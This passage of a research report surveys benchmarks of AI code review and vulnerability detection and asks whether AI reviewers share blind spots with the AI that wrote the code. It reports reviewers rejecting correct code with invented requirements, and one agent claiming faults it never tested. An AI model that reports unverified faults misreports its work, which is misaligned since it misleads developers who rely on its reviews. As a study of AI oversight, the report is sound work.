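DoorDash tried to reduce this problem by scoring each reviewer against every confirmed issue that people or any of the AI systems had found. That gave 832 issues in 105 pull requests, or about eight each. The best pair of models, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Fable 5, caught 65.2% of them, weighted by severity. The total still leaves out issues that everyone missed, so true recall must be lower. Planting bugs would give a complete count, but the planted bugs that Kumar and colleagues used were mostly in changes of about five lines and were much easier to find than real ones.

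All these tests examine individual changes, so they don't measure how well AI finds vulnerabilities when it scans a whole project.

These tests also can't show how well reviewers handle code written mainly by AI. The changes in CRBugBench date from 2015 to 2026, so people probably wrote most of them. The half that relies on later bug reports tends to contain older code, because users need time to find bugs and developers need time to fix them. AI-written changes may contain different kinds of bugs, or come with confident descriptions like the one that misled every model in the Selenium task. Yang and colleagues recommend that teams try their method on their own repositories. A company whose agents write most of its code could do this with recent changes, but it would have to wait for people to discover the bugs its reviewers missed.

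## Tests of vulnerability detection in functions, files and whole projects

A diff shows a reviewer where to look, but a vulnerability that got past review can stay for years in code that nobody is changing. Finding it requires deciding where to look as well as whether the code there is safe. Early tests left out the search by giving a model one function at a time, while more recent ones give an agent the whole project.

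### Judging one function at a time

PrimeVul, a collection of about 236,000 labelled C and C++ functions, is the usual example of the early tests. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced it to provide more accurate labels than earlier collections and a more realistic mix of safe and vulnerable code. The paper measured the share of vulnerable functions that a model missed when false alarms were limited to 0.5% of the safe ones.

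That limit is strict because vulnerable functions are rare. If 100 of a project's 10,000 functions are vulnerable, a detector that wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones produces 990 false alarms, which would make the real findings hard to pick out. At 0.5%, it produces about 50.

*Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models* (2024) describes models' F1 scores on PrimeVul as low. It also reports that on DiverseVul, a similar collection, models had trouble with projects they hadn't seen in training.

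Newer models still struggled with single functions in 2025. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey paper), tested six models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions. The average F1 was 0.65 for C, 0.66 for C++ and 0.68 for Java. A detector that called every function vulnerable would score 0.67. The models caught roughly 86% of the vulnerable C functions, but their F1 score implies that they also flagged nearly four in five of the safe ones.

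Part of the weakness comes from the task because, as in Veracode's tests, a model given only one function can't determine whether another function has already made the data safe. *SecCodePRM* (2026) attributes models' poor recall on code fragments partly to missing program context. Low scores on isolated functions are therefore weak evidence of how well agents that can open other files would perform.

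### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a two-year competition for systems that had to find and fix vulnerabilities without human interaction. Trail of Bits (2025), a security company whose system came second, explains that teams earned points for finding a vulnerability, proving it existed and patching it correctly, with credit for speed and accuracy. The organisers planted vulnerabilities in real open-source projects written in C and Java, so they knew how many there were to find.

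| | Semifinal (August 2024) | Final (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 5 | 28 |
| Planted vulnerabilities found | 22 | 54 |
| Planted vulnerabilities patched | 15 | 43 |
| Real vulnerabilities found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA reports that the share of planted vulnerabilities found rose from 37% in the first round to 86% in the second. The 86% matches the count in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, which gives 54 vulnerabilities found in 63 challenges. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of 70 planted vulnerabilities, which would make the share 77%. The share roughly doubled either way, although the two rounds used different projects.

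Both percentages combine the findings of all the competing teams. A company running only one of the systems should expect lower recall, because the combined total includes vulnerabilities that only one team found.

*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026) calls the competition's final the largest evaluation of autonomous vulnerability analysis. The systems searched 54 million lines of code at a total cost of $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. DARPA's often-quoted figure of $152 per successful task seems to count every team's successes separately, including proofs and patches for the same vulnerability. Dividing the total cost by the 72 different vulnerabilities found, planted and real, gives about $5,000 each. This overstates the cost for a company running one system, because the seven finalists duplicated much of each other's work.

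### Finding a bug with and without a description

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test built from 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 projects. The median project has 387,491 lines. Google's OSS-Fuzz service found the vulnerabilities by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs until something goes wrong. In the main task, an agent receives the code from before the fix and a short description of the vulnerability, typically 24 words long. It must produce an input that triggers a memory error in the old version but not in the fixed one.

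At first, the highest success rates were 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and, on a subset of 300 tasks, 22.0% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. In two thirds of the tasks, the original triggering input was longer than 100 bytes, and agents succeeded on only about 10% of these. Longer inputs usually mean that the program does more processing before it reaches the faulty code, so the agent has more conditions to satisfy.

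Different agents also solved different tasks. Four agent programs running the same model, GPT-4.1, together solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. Differences like these make an additional checker worthwhile.

Scores on CyberGym then rose quickly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached 83.1% in April 2026, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* by the security company depthfirst, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%. depthfirst argues that the main task no longer distinguishes between the best systems. Some of the remaining failures come from faults in the test, such as descriptions that don't match the fix, so the difference between 90% and 95% may mean little.

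The description also makes the task much easier than a real search, because it reveals that a vulnerability exists, what kind it is and roughly where it is. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the vulnerabilities with a description but 3.5% without one.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) removed the description altogether. Agents had to find a vulnerability, write an input that triggers it and fix it without breaking the project's tests. The benchmark has 920 vulnerabilities, and the median project has 613,227 lines. Each attempt was limited to 90 minutes and, except in the last row of the table, $10.

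| Model | Triggered any crash | Fixed the crash, tests passed | Fixed the intended bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

When Shi and colleagues supplied the triggering input and a record of the crash, the same models fixed 83–87% of the bugs. Finding the vulnerabilities was therefore much harder than repairing them.

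GPT-5.4's 22.2% is probably lower than its true recall, because many of the projects had more than one vulnerability and an agent could finish after fixing one other than the intended bug. An agent that kept searching would probably reach the intended bug more often. The 67.9% figure, however, overstates the share of vulnerabilities an agent would find, because any single crash counted as a success.

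Budget mattered about as much as the choice of model. Claude Opus 4.6 costs more per token than the other models, and removing the cost limit raised its rate of successful fixes by nearly 25 percentage points. A model's low score under a fixed budget may therefore reflect its price more than its ability.

Both CyberGym tests cover only memory errors in C and C++ that tools can detect while the program runs. An agent would get no credit for noticing that a shop's software charges the wrong delivery fee, because the program keeps running normally.

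### The project-scale study

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) included vulnerabilities that don't cause crashes. The study tested two general coding agents, Codex (with GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6), alongside five specialised AI tools and four traditional static analysers. The tools searched for 265 known vulnerabilities of eight kinds, 110 in C or C++ and 155 in Java. Li and colleagues told the agents which kind of vulnerability to look for and turned off internet search. A tool got credit for a vulnerability if it reported the right place in the code.

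The table shows recall for the two agents and for CodeQL, a widely used static analyser. In a memory leak, a program reserves memory and never releases it. In a use-after-free error, it uses memory it has already released. In a null pointer error, it tries to use an address that points to nothing.

| Vulnerabilities | Cases | Codex | Claude Code | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leaks | 50 | 68% | 80% | 6% |
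| Use-after-free errors | 25 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| Null pointer errors | 35 | 63% | 46% | 34% |
| All C and C++ | 110 | 60% | 59% | 14% |
| All Java | 155 | 64% | 82% | 14% |

The agents' average recall in C and C++ was about 60%, far higher than that of the traditional tools. The specialised AI tools for C and C++ did much worse than CodeQL. KNighter found none of the 110 vulnerabilities, and RepoAudit found two, even with the same GPT-5.4 model as Codex. RepoAudit has the model describe possible routes through the code in a fixed format and then applies fixed rules to them, whereas Codex can choose what to read and change its approach as it goes. This suggests that a rigid procedure can prevent a tool from using most of a better model's ability.

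#### Large files and unfamiliar function names

The vulnerabilities that the agents missed tended to be in larger files. One was a memory leak in a file of more than 17,000 lines. The code calls `nlmsg_new` to reserve memory for a message, and on one path it returns without releasing that memory. Codex and Claude Code both opened the file and ran text searches for functions that reserve memory, but neither identified `nlmsg_new` as one. Li and colleagues think the file's size and complexity were the likely reason.

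Large projects often write their own functions for reserving and releasing memory, and a search for the standard names won't find them. Li and colleagues tested how much this mattered by giving the tools a complete list of each project's memory functions. Recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% for Codex, from 80% to 96% for Claude Code, and from 6% to 56% for CodeQL.

With the list, Codex missed 5 of the 50 leaks instead of 16, and Claude Code missed 2 instead of 10. These reductions, by factors of about three and about five, are larger than the reduction on CRBugBench from five months of progress in Claude models, though the tasks are very different. An up-to-date list could be a low-effort way to improve checking in a project whose agents keep adding new helper functions.

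Some of that gain might not carry over to ordinary use, because the lists were complete and included the functions involved in each known leak, while a team's own list would probably have gaps. The researchers reported only recall for this experiment, so it's unclear whether the lists also changed the number of false alarms.

#### Why methods that use graphs were less affected

File size made little difference to two specialised Java tools, INFERROI and IRIS. INFERROI looks for resource leaks, such as a file that a program opens and never closes. It uses a model to label the statements that acquire, release or check a resource. An ordinary algorithm then searches a control-flow graph, the diagram of points and arrows used to calculate cyclomatic complexity, and reports any route on which the program acquires a resource but never releases it.

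The algorithm follows a route the same way whether it is near the beginning or the end of a huge file. Unrelated code isn't on the route, so it can't distract the model or fill its context. An agent instead reads selected parts of the text and has to work out the routes itself.

IRIS lists every function that a project defines or imports, rather than guessing which names to search for. A model then labels the functions where untrusted data could enter and those where it could do harm. CodeQL traces whether data can travel from the first group to the second.

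These tools were less sensitive to file size, but they found fewer flaws than the coding agents. IRIS found 33 of the 105 vulnerabilities of the kinds it covers, compared with 60 for Codex and 82 for Claude Code. INFERROI caught 66% of the resource leaks, while Codex caught 78% and Claude Code 90%. The graph is useful only if the model labels the code correctly, and a fixed procedure can't recover from a wrong label. Li and colleagues recommend combining the agents' flexibility with this kind of analysis.

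### Why longer functions can be easier and larger files harder

In apparent contrast, Wu and colleagues found that the six models' F1 scores tended to rise with function length across four groups, from under 30 lines to 90 or more. The trend was statistically significant for C and C++. The researchers suggest that longer functions provide more context or clearer signs of a vulnerability.

The choice of F1 may explain some of the trend. In a balanced sample, a detector that flags half the functions at random gets an F1 of 0.5, and one that flags everything gets 0.67. If the models flagged long functions more often, their scores would have risen even without any improvement in telling safe code from unsafe code.

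The two findings are compatible even if the trend is real. A file of 17,000 lines is almost 190 times as long as the shortest function in the longest group. Wu and colleagues also gave the model the whole function, so a longer one was more likely to include the check or release that determines whether the code is safe. An agent searching a project reads only the code it opens, so a longer file may contain useful context that the agent never reads, and the extra code makes the relevant lines harder to find.

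The experiment with memory functions supports this explanation. With the list, the agents knew what to search for and found at least 90% of the leaks, even though the files were just as large. Most of their earlier misses on leaks therefore came from failing to find the relevant code rather than from misjudging it. The explanation also fits the CRBugBench results, where the diff pointed to the right area and the largest models nearly always opened the file with the bug but often failed to recognise it.

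If this is right, a project that keeps adding code to large files will become harder to search than one that puts the same code in smaller files. Neither study tested that directly, and large files may also contain harder bugs for other reasons.

### False alarms in live projects

Known vulnerabilities are useful for measuring recall, but searching current code also produces warnings that someone must investigate. Li and colleagues ran the tools on 24 active open-source projects or parts of projects, including sections of Linux. They used Codex to judge whether each of 6,442 sampled warnings was real. People checked 621 of those judgements and agreed with 94% of them.

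| Agent | Warnings | False | Judged real | False in C and C++ | False in Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 44 | 9 | 35 | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code | 131 | 103 | 28 | 74% | 82% |

Claude Code issued three times as many warnings as Codex but found fewer vulnerabilities that the researchers judged real. It ran about 21 commands or other tool calls per warning, while Codex ran 32, so Codex seems to have investigated more before reporting. Codex also judged the warnings, which could have favoured its own. However, people checked up to five accepted and five rejected warnings per tool per project, which should have covered nearly all of Codex's because it issued so few.

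About one in five of Claude Code's warnings identified a real vulnerability. In the earlier invented example, a finding needed at least a one-in-three chance of being right to be worth a developer's time. A search with this false-alarm rate could take more time than it saves, unless the vulnerabilities it finds are serious.

The traditional tools could be far worse. CodeQL issued 6,345 warnings about one multimedia project, and 76% of those sampled were false. Most of the false warnings arose because the project's programmers don't check for an empty result from certain functions that never return one. IRIS's false discovery rate, the share of its warnings that were wrong, was 98% with GPT-4 and 79% with GPT-5.4.

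Some false alarms resemble the non-local bugs that reviewers miss. Claude Code warned that one Linux function could return without releasing memory, but the function's caller released it. About a fifth of Claude Code's false alarms came from similar failures to follow the code far enough. Another 42% came from treating harmless code as relevant to a vulnerability.

Codex may have achieved its low false-alarm rate by reporting fewer real flaws. Nobody could measure its recall on the live projects, but judging by the known vulnerabilities, it probably missed at least a third of the flaws it was looking for.

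### The cost of searching a whole project

On average, Codex cost $5.38 and took 15 minutes per project, while Claude Code cost $9.67 and took 13 minutes. Across all 24 projects, each vulnerability judged real cost about $3.70 to find with Codex and $8.30 with Claude Code, not counting any time people spend on false alarms.

These searches were cheap partly because the agents skipped most of the code. The projects average about a million lines each, and Codex processed an average of 2 million tokens per project, or less than two tokens per line. A line of code usually takes several tokens, and the total counts some material more than once. In larger projects, such a search covers only a sample of the code, which could help explain why file size matters.

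More exhaustive methods cost far more. RepoAudit averaged $173 per C or C++ project with Claude Sonnet 3.5, and its most expensive search cost $1,248 and used 225 million input tokens. LLMDFA, which tries to explore every path through a Java program, averaged 33 hours per project with GPT-4. Neither found many vulnerabilities for what it cost, so spending more on a search doesn't guarantee higher recall.

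Frequent searches would also be expensive. At Codex's average price, a company that merges 30,000 changes a day, as Anthropic did in September 2026, would pay about $160,000 a day to search one typical project after every merge. Searching once a night would cost about $5, but a new vulnerability could remain in the code for up to a day before the next search, and longer if that search missed it.

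### How much newer models may change the results

By December 2026, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 were well behind the strongest public models, which included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Sonnet 4.6 wasn't Anthropic's strongest model even when it was new. Recall with current models is probably higher than Li and colleagues found.

Other tests suggest that the difference could be large. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex triggered a crash in 30.2% of its tasks and GPT-5.4 in 67.9%, although GPT-5.4 was tested on more tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some people consider GPT-5.5, the next version, equal to the preview version of Claude Mythos on a range of security benchmarks.

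Later progress is easier to see in exploitation, which means turning a known vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 42.4% of the tasks in the ExploitGym benchmark, up from 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On another benchmark, ExploitBench, the score rose from 78.5% to 100%. Both tests start from a known vulnerability, so they are weak evidence of how well models find vulnerabilities in large files.

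The training data of newer models may also include more of the old vulnerabilities. OpenAI therefore built an additional test from vulnerabilities dated June to August 2026, and Vals AI, which runs independent benchmarks, uses vulnerabilities from after the period CyberGym originally covered. Shi and colleagues found no significant difference between vulnerabilities disclosed before and after the models' training data ended, but they checked only Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

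It is unknown how much of the file-size problem remains. A stronger model might recognise a function like `nlmsg_new` without a list, or read more of the project for the same price. When Li and colleagues replaced the older models in the specialised tools with GPT-5.4, precision often improved but recall barely changed, so the gains from a newer model will depend partly on the tool.

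## Whether AI reviewers miss more bugs in AI-written code

A model may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code it is reviewing, especially if they are the same model or closely related. A model that misreads "free on orders of $50 or more" as "free above $50" will write `>` instead of `>=` in the delivery function and then miss the error in review.

### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an early test of AI review on AI-written code. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find problems in ChatGPT's answers. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same underlying model. To get known bugs, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle ones into ChatGPT's code and describe each as if they had found it in review. They also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then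 ranked critiques of the code without knowing who had written them, and OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning.

The contractors preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. But it invented bugs more often than the human reviewers did. Reviewers who started from its critique wrote more complete reviews than reviewers working alone, and invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did.

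McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, contractors agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they lowered the rating that much 6% of the time. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to. Most of these answers weren't code.

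A model can evidently catch some of a related model's mistakes. However, these tests provide little evidence on whether related models miss the same bugs, because people wrote the inserted bugs and had already noticed the natural ones. The code was also short, and no task involved several files.

### OpenAI's comparison of AI-written and human-written code

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's December 2025 study of its own AI reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Those comments led to a code change 46% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on human-written pull requests.

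OpenAI also ran a controlled test using issues that an earlier AI reviewer had found in its codebase and people had confirmed. It measured GPT-5.1-Codex's recall, the share of these issues the model found, with different amounts of computing power. Recall was consistently higher on human-written code, and it fell faster on AI-written code as computing power decreased. OpenAI showed both patterns in charts but gave no recall figures in the text.

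The reviewer found a large share of the serious issues using a fraction of the tokens that the writer had used, and extra computing power mostly reduced false alarms. But the results suggest that a company that cuts back on review loses more recall on AI-written code than on human-written code.

OpenAI concluded that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" on both kinds of code and that oversight was not being meaningfully weakened. That is a fair description of 46% against 53%, but those figures don't measure missed bugs. They depend on how many comments are right and how authors respond, and an author might abandon a poor AI-written change instead of fixing it. There is also no figure for human-written pull requests to compare with the 36%. The controlled test measured recall and found a gap.

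The true gap in recall could be larger than the measured one, because the test set included only issues that an OpenAI model had already found and a person had confirmed. It therefore left out any bug that all of OpenAI's models overlook, and such bugs may be more common in code that those models wrote. The measured gap could also be too large, if the AI-written changes happened to contain harder issues for reasons unrelated to who wrote them. OpenAI acknowledged that the two groups of pull requests differ.

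Even a modest gap in recall between human-written and AI-written code would matter as AI writes more of the code, as would lower recall on complex changes. If AI reviewers caught 70% of the bugs in human-written code and 60% of those in AI-written code, they would miss almost a fifth more bugs when the AI-written share of bugs rose from 20% to 80%, even if the total number of bugs stayed the same.

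Trębacz and colleagues didn't compare their reviewer with one from another company, so their test can't separate the effect of a blind spot shared by the AI writer and reviewer from the effect of AI-written code being harder to check.

### How shared mistakes weaken a second check

Two reviewers who each miss 30% of bugs will both miss 9% if their misses are unrelated and 30% if they miss the same ones. For cases in between, let ρ be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical:

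share that both miss = 0.3² + ρ × 0.3 × 0.7

| Correlation | Both miss | Second reviewer's recall on what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

The last column could also describe an AI reviewer's recall on AI-written code. A coding agent that rereads and tests its work acts as a first reviewer and removes the bugs it can recognise. A similar model is more likely to miss the bugs that remain. With a correlation of 0.5, a reviewer that normally catches 70% of bugs would catch 35% of these.

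The correlation between people and Claude Opus 5 on CRBugBench is roughly 0.17, but it is unknown for an AI writer and its own reviewer.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program independently and taking a majority vote of the programs' outputs. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

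Twenty-three of the programs gave the right result more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, each program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0° or 180° if they do, but more than one programmer forgot about 180°.

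Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that testing might remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the same is true of AI-written code, a second reviewer helps least with the bugs that survive an agent's own tests. Their experiment covered one program of up to about a thousand lines, and they warned that the result might not extend to other programs.

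In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to 23 AI models in five agent systems and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the initial 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Even some programs written by different agents in different languages shared failures.

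Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once. About 68% of the possible groups never failed, and the rest averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than the average for a single program. Adding a second and third version therefore tended to eliminate failures or not help at all, depending on which programs a team combined.

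Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had used the same specification but judged that ambiguity caused none of the shared faults they examined. If ambiguity does cause the AI agents' shared failures, an AI reviewer from another company could easily misread the same sentence, and a clearer specification would help more than adding another model.

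### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Two 2025 studies found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that errors are substantially more correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or basic design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found the same trend using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected when two models are both usually right. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

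*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

This could work against AI review. Better reviewers catch a larger share of bugs in general, but the bugs that better writers leave behind may increasingly be ones the reviewers also miss. However, the evidence comes largely from multiple-choice questions. A model can answer a question wrongly and still recognise the same mistake in someone else's work, so these studies can't measure how much recall is lost in code review.

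### Reviews by the same model and by a different one

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then had both models review every draft. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Passed after review |
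|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two thirds of its own failing drafts, so most of its mistakes were not permanent blind spots. Claude fixed five more of those drafts than GPT-5.5 did, but Claude was also much better at these problems, which could explain the difference without shared blind spots. The two reviewers did equally well on Claude's ten failing drafts. Ten drafts are too few to settle the question, but they give no sign that a reviewer has a large advantage just because it is a different model from the one that wrote the code.

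Some of the fixes didn't correct bugs. In one case, the reviewer only removed formatting that had prevented the scoring program from reading the solution. Agents that can run tests might produce quite different results.

Song tested whether adding a second model to a review catches more errors. The test used 150 errors planted in ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The two Claude reviews also overlapped more, with both finding 52.2% of the errors that either found, compared with 37–46% when the models differed.

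But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer. On the code modules alone, Claude did better than the other models. Song also couldn't fully verify the records of the Claude reviews. More fundamentally, the errors were planted rather than made by Claude, so they are a poor test of whether it overlooks its own mistakes.

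Having another company's model review important code still seems a sensible precaution, if that model is about as capable as the one that wrote the code. In Song's test, a cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

### Reviewers that reject correct code

GPT-5.5 lowered Claude's score by rewriting 13 working programs into broken ones. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) studied this tendency to find fault with correct code, which they call overcorrection. They gave five models a written requirement and a short program, either correct or buggy, and asked them to judge without running the program whether it met the requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix.

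On one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 73.2% when also asked to explain and fix any problem. It accepted fewer buggy programs under the longer prompt too, so it had become stricter with correct and buggy programs alike. When the five models tested wrongly rejected a program, they claimed a general logic error in 48.2% of their explanations, often without giving an input that would make the program fail. In another 14.1%, they invented a requirement that wasn't in the task.

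*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated the study with six newer models and checked whether the programs were labelled correctly. The original code for verifying one of the three benchmarks had never run its tests, so it passed any program that loaded. The labels marked some buggy programs as correct and some correct ones as buggy.

The table shows the share of "correct" programs that reviewers rejected. The last two rows also include programs in Java.

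| Models and answer key | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, disputed programs also examined individually | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The longer prompt still had an effect, but it shrank from about 19 percentage points to about two. The first two rows differ in the models, their settings and how Farrag accessed them, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better models.

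The last row is lower mainly because many rejections turned out to be justified. Farrag found 79 programs that had passed the stronger tests but failed on some valid input, and reviewers had often named the exact defect. But Farrag looked hardest at programs that reviewers had rejected, so programs that everyone accepted may contain more undiscovered defects. The true rate of false rejection may therefore be slightly higher than the table shows.

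If a team submits 100 programs and ten are buggy, the adjusted figures imply that either prompt would catch 9.9 of the ten. Asking for explanations and fixes would add about two false rejections, which seems worthwhile because 93.1% of the fixes for buggy programs passed the available tests. The near-perfect recall won't carry over to ordinary pull requests, because the tested programs were short, self-contained functions with known bugs.

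Automatically applying a reviewer's fixes is riskier. When reviewers rejected programs that still counted as correct after the extra checks, 35 of the 121 fixes they proposed failed the tests or didn't run. An agent that keeps editing until its reviewer approves could introduce bugs this way.

Stronger models were less affected by the wording. Using the labels in the third row, the longer prompt raised false rejections by 1.9 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.8 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Letting a model run code did not eliminate false rejections. A Codex agent using GPT-6.2 Astra accepted none of 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of 143 programs labelled correct. It ran commands in 171 of the reviews, but in 168 of those it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only that, so it didn't test whether the fault it had reported was real.

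### Models trained on code they approved

Shared blind spots could also accumulate if developers train new models on AI-written code that AI reviewers approved, because the new models may learn the mistakes the reviewers missed. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, simulated an extreme version of this with four small models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 samples, and the researchers trained the model on those samples.

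Filtering a model's training code with a reviewer helps only if the reviewer accepts correct programs more often than buggy ones. Suppose 60% of a model's programs are correct, and its reviewer accepts 90% of correct programs and 30% of buggy ones. Out of 100 programs, it accepts 54 correct and 12 buggy ones, so the next training set is 82% correct. If the reviewer accepts 90% of both kinds, the training set is still 60% correct. More generally, Song and colleagues proved that when a model gives the same approval score to everything it is likely to write, training on the code it approves is mathematically the same as training on all its code.

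The researchers compared using no filter with using two kinds of filter. External filters checked whether the code compiled or whether it was too short or repetitive. In self-review, the model scored its own code. The table gives the share of HumanEval+ problems solved, using the better filter of each kind.

| Model | At the start | No filter | External filter | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
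| SantaCoder 1.1B | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama 7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got much worse under every method. In the clearest case of failed self-review, approval scores rose while the model solved fewer problems. With Qwen2.5-Coder in the fifth round, 32.0% of the programs that passed self-review ran successfully, about the same as the 33.4% with no filter. Among programs that passed the compilation check, 89.8% ran successfully.

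Song and colleagues concluded that stable training of this kind needs verification from outside the model. Their results support this only weakly. For three of the four models, self-review produced the highest final HumanEval+ score. Neither the external filters nor adding 5% fresh, verified code to each round prevented the decline.

The experiment is also far from how people review code or how companies train leading models. The models scored code by how predictable it was to them, or by whether they assigned "good" a higher probability than "bad" as a description of it. They never wrote a review or ran a test. The external filters stood in for human review but didn't check whether a program worked correctly. Many of the additional checks relied on a single training run, so some of the differences between filters could be due to chance.

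## Tests of AI-written repairs

A complete repair closes every path to the fault, keeps the program's other behaviour intact and adds no new fault. A repair is therefore much harder to confirm than a bug report, which needs only one failing input.

Suppose the online shop's checkout wrongly accepts orders with nothing in them. The receipt page divides the order total by the number of items, so an empty order makes it crash. An agent asked to fix the crash might add a guard, a line that checks for trouble just before the dangerous step:

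```
def average_price(total, items):
    if items == 0: return 0
    return total / items
```

The receipt page now works. But the checkout still accepts empty orders and charges five dollars to deliver them. The monthly sales report, which does the same division, still crashes. A complete repair would make the checkout refuse empty orders. An agent could go too far and refuse any order with fewer than two items, which would stop both crashes but turn away customers who want only one item.

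Both of these bad fixes would pass a test that only repeats the original crash. If a team's checks find 80% of defects and 60% of its repairs are complete, the team has eliminated 48% of the defects but may believe it has eliminated 80%.

### The FLAWED study

In August 2026, the password manager company 1Password published *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet. The acronym stands for "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects". The researchers tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities in software such as Linux, Google Chrome and the mail server Exim. Developers had disclosed all six between late March and mid-May, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The researchers chose only vulnerabilities whose official fix involved several files, functions or code paths.

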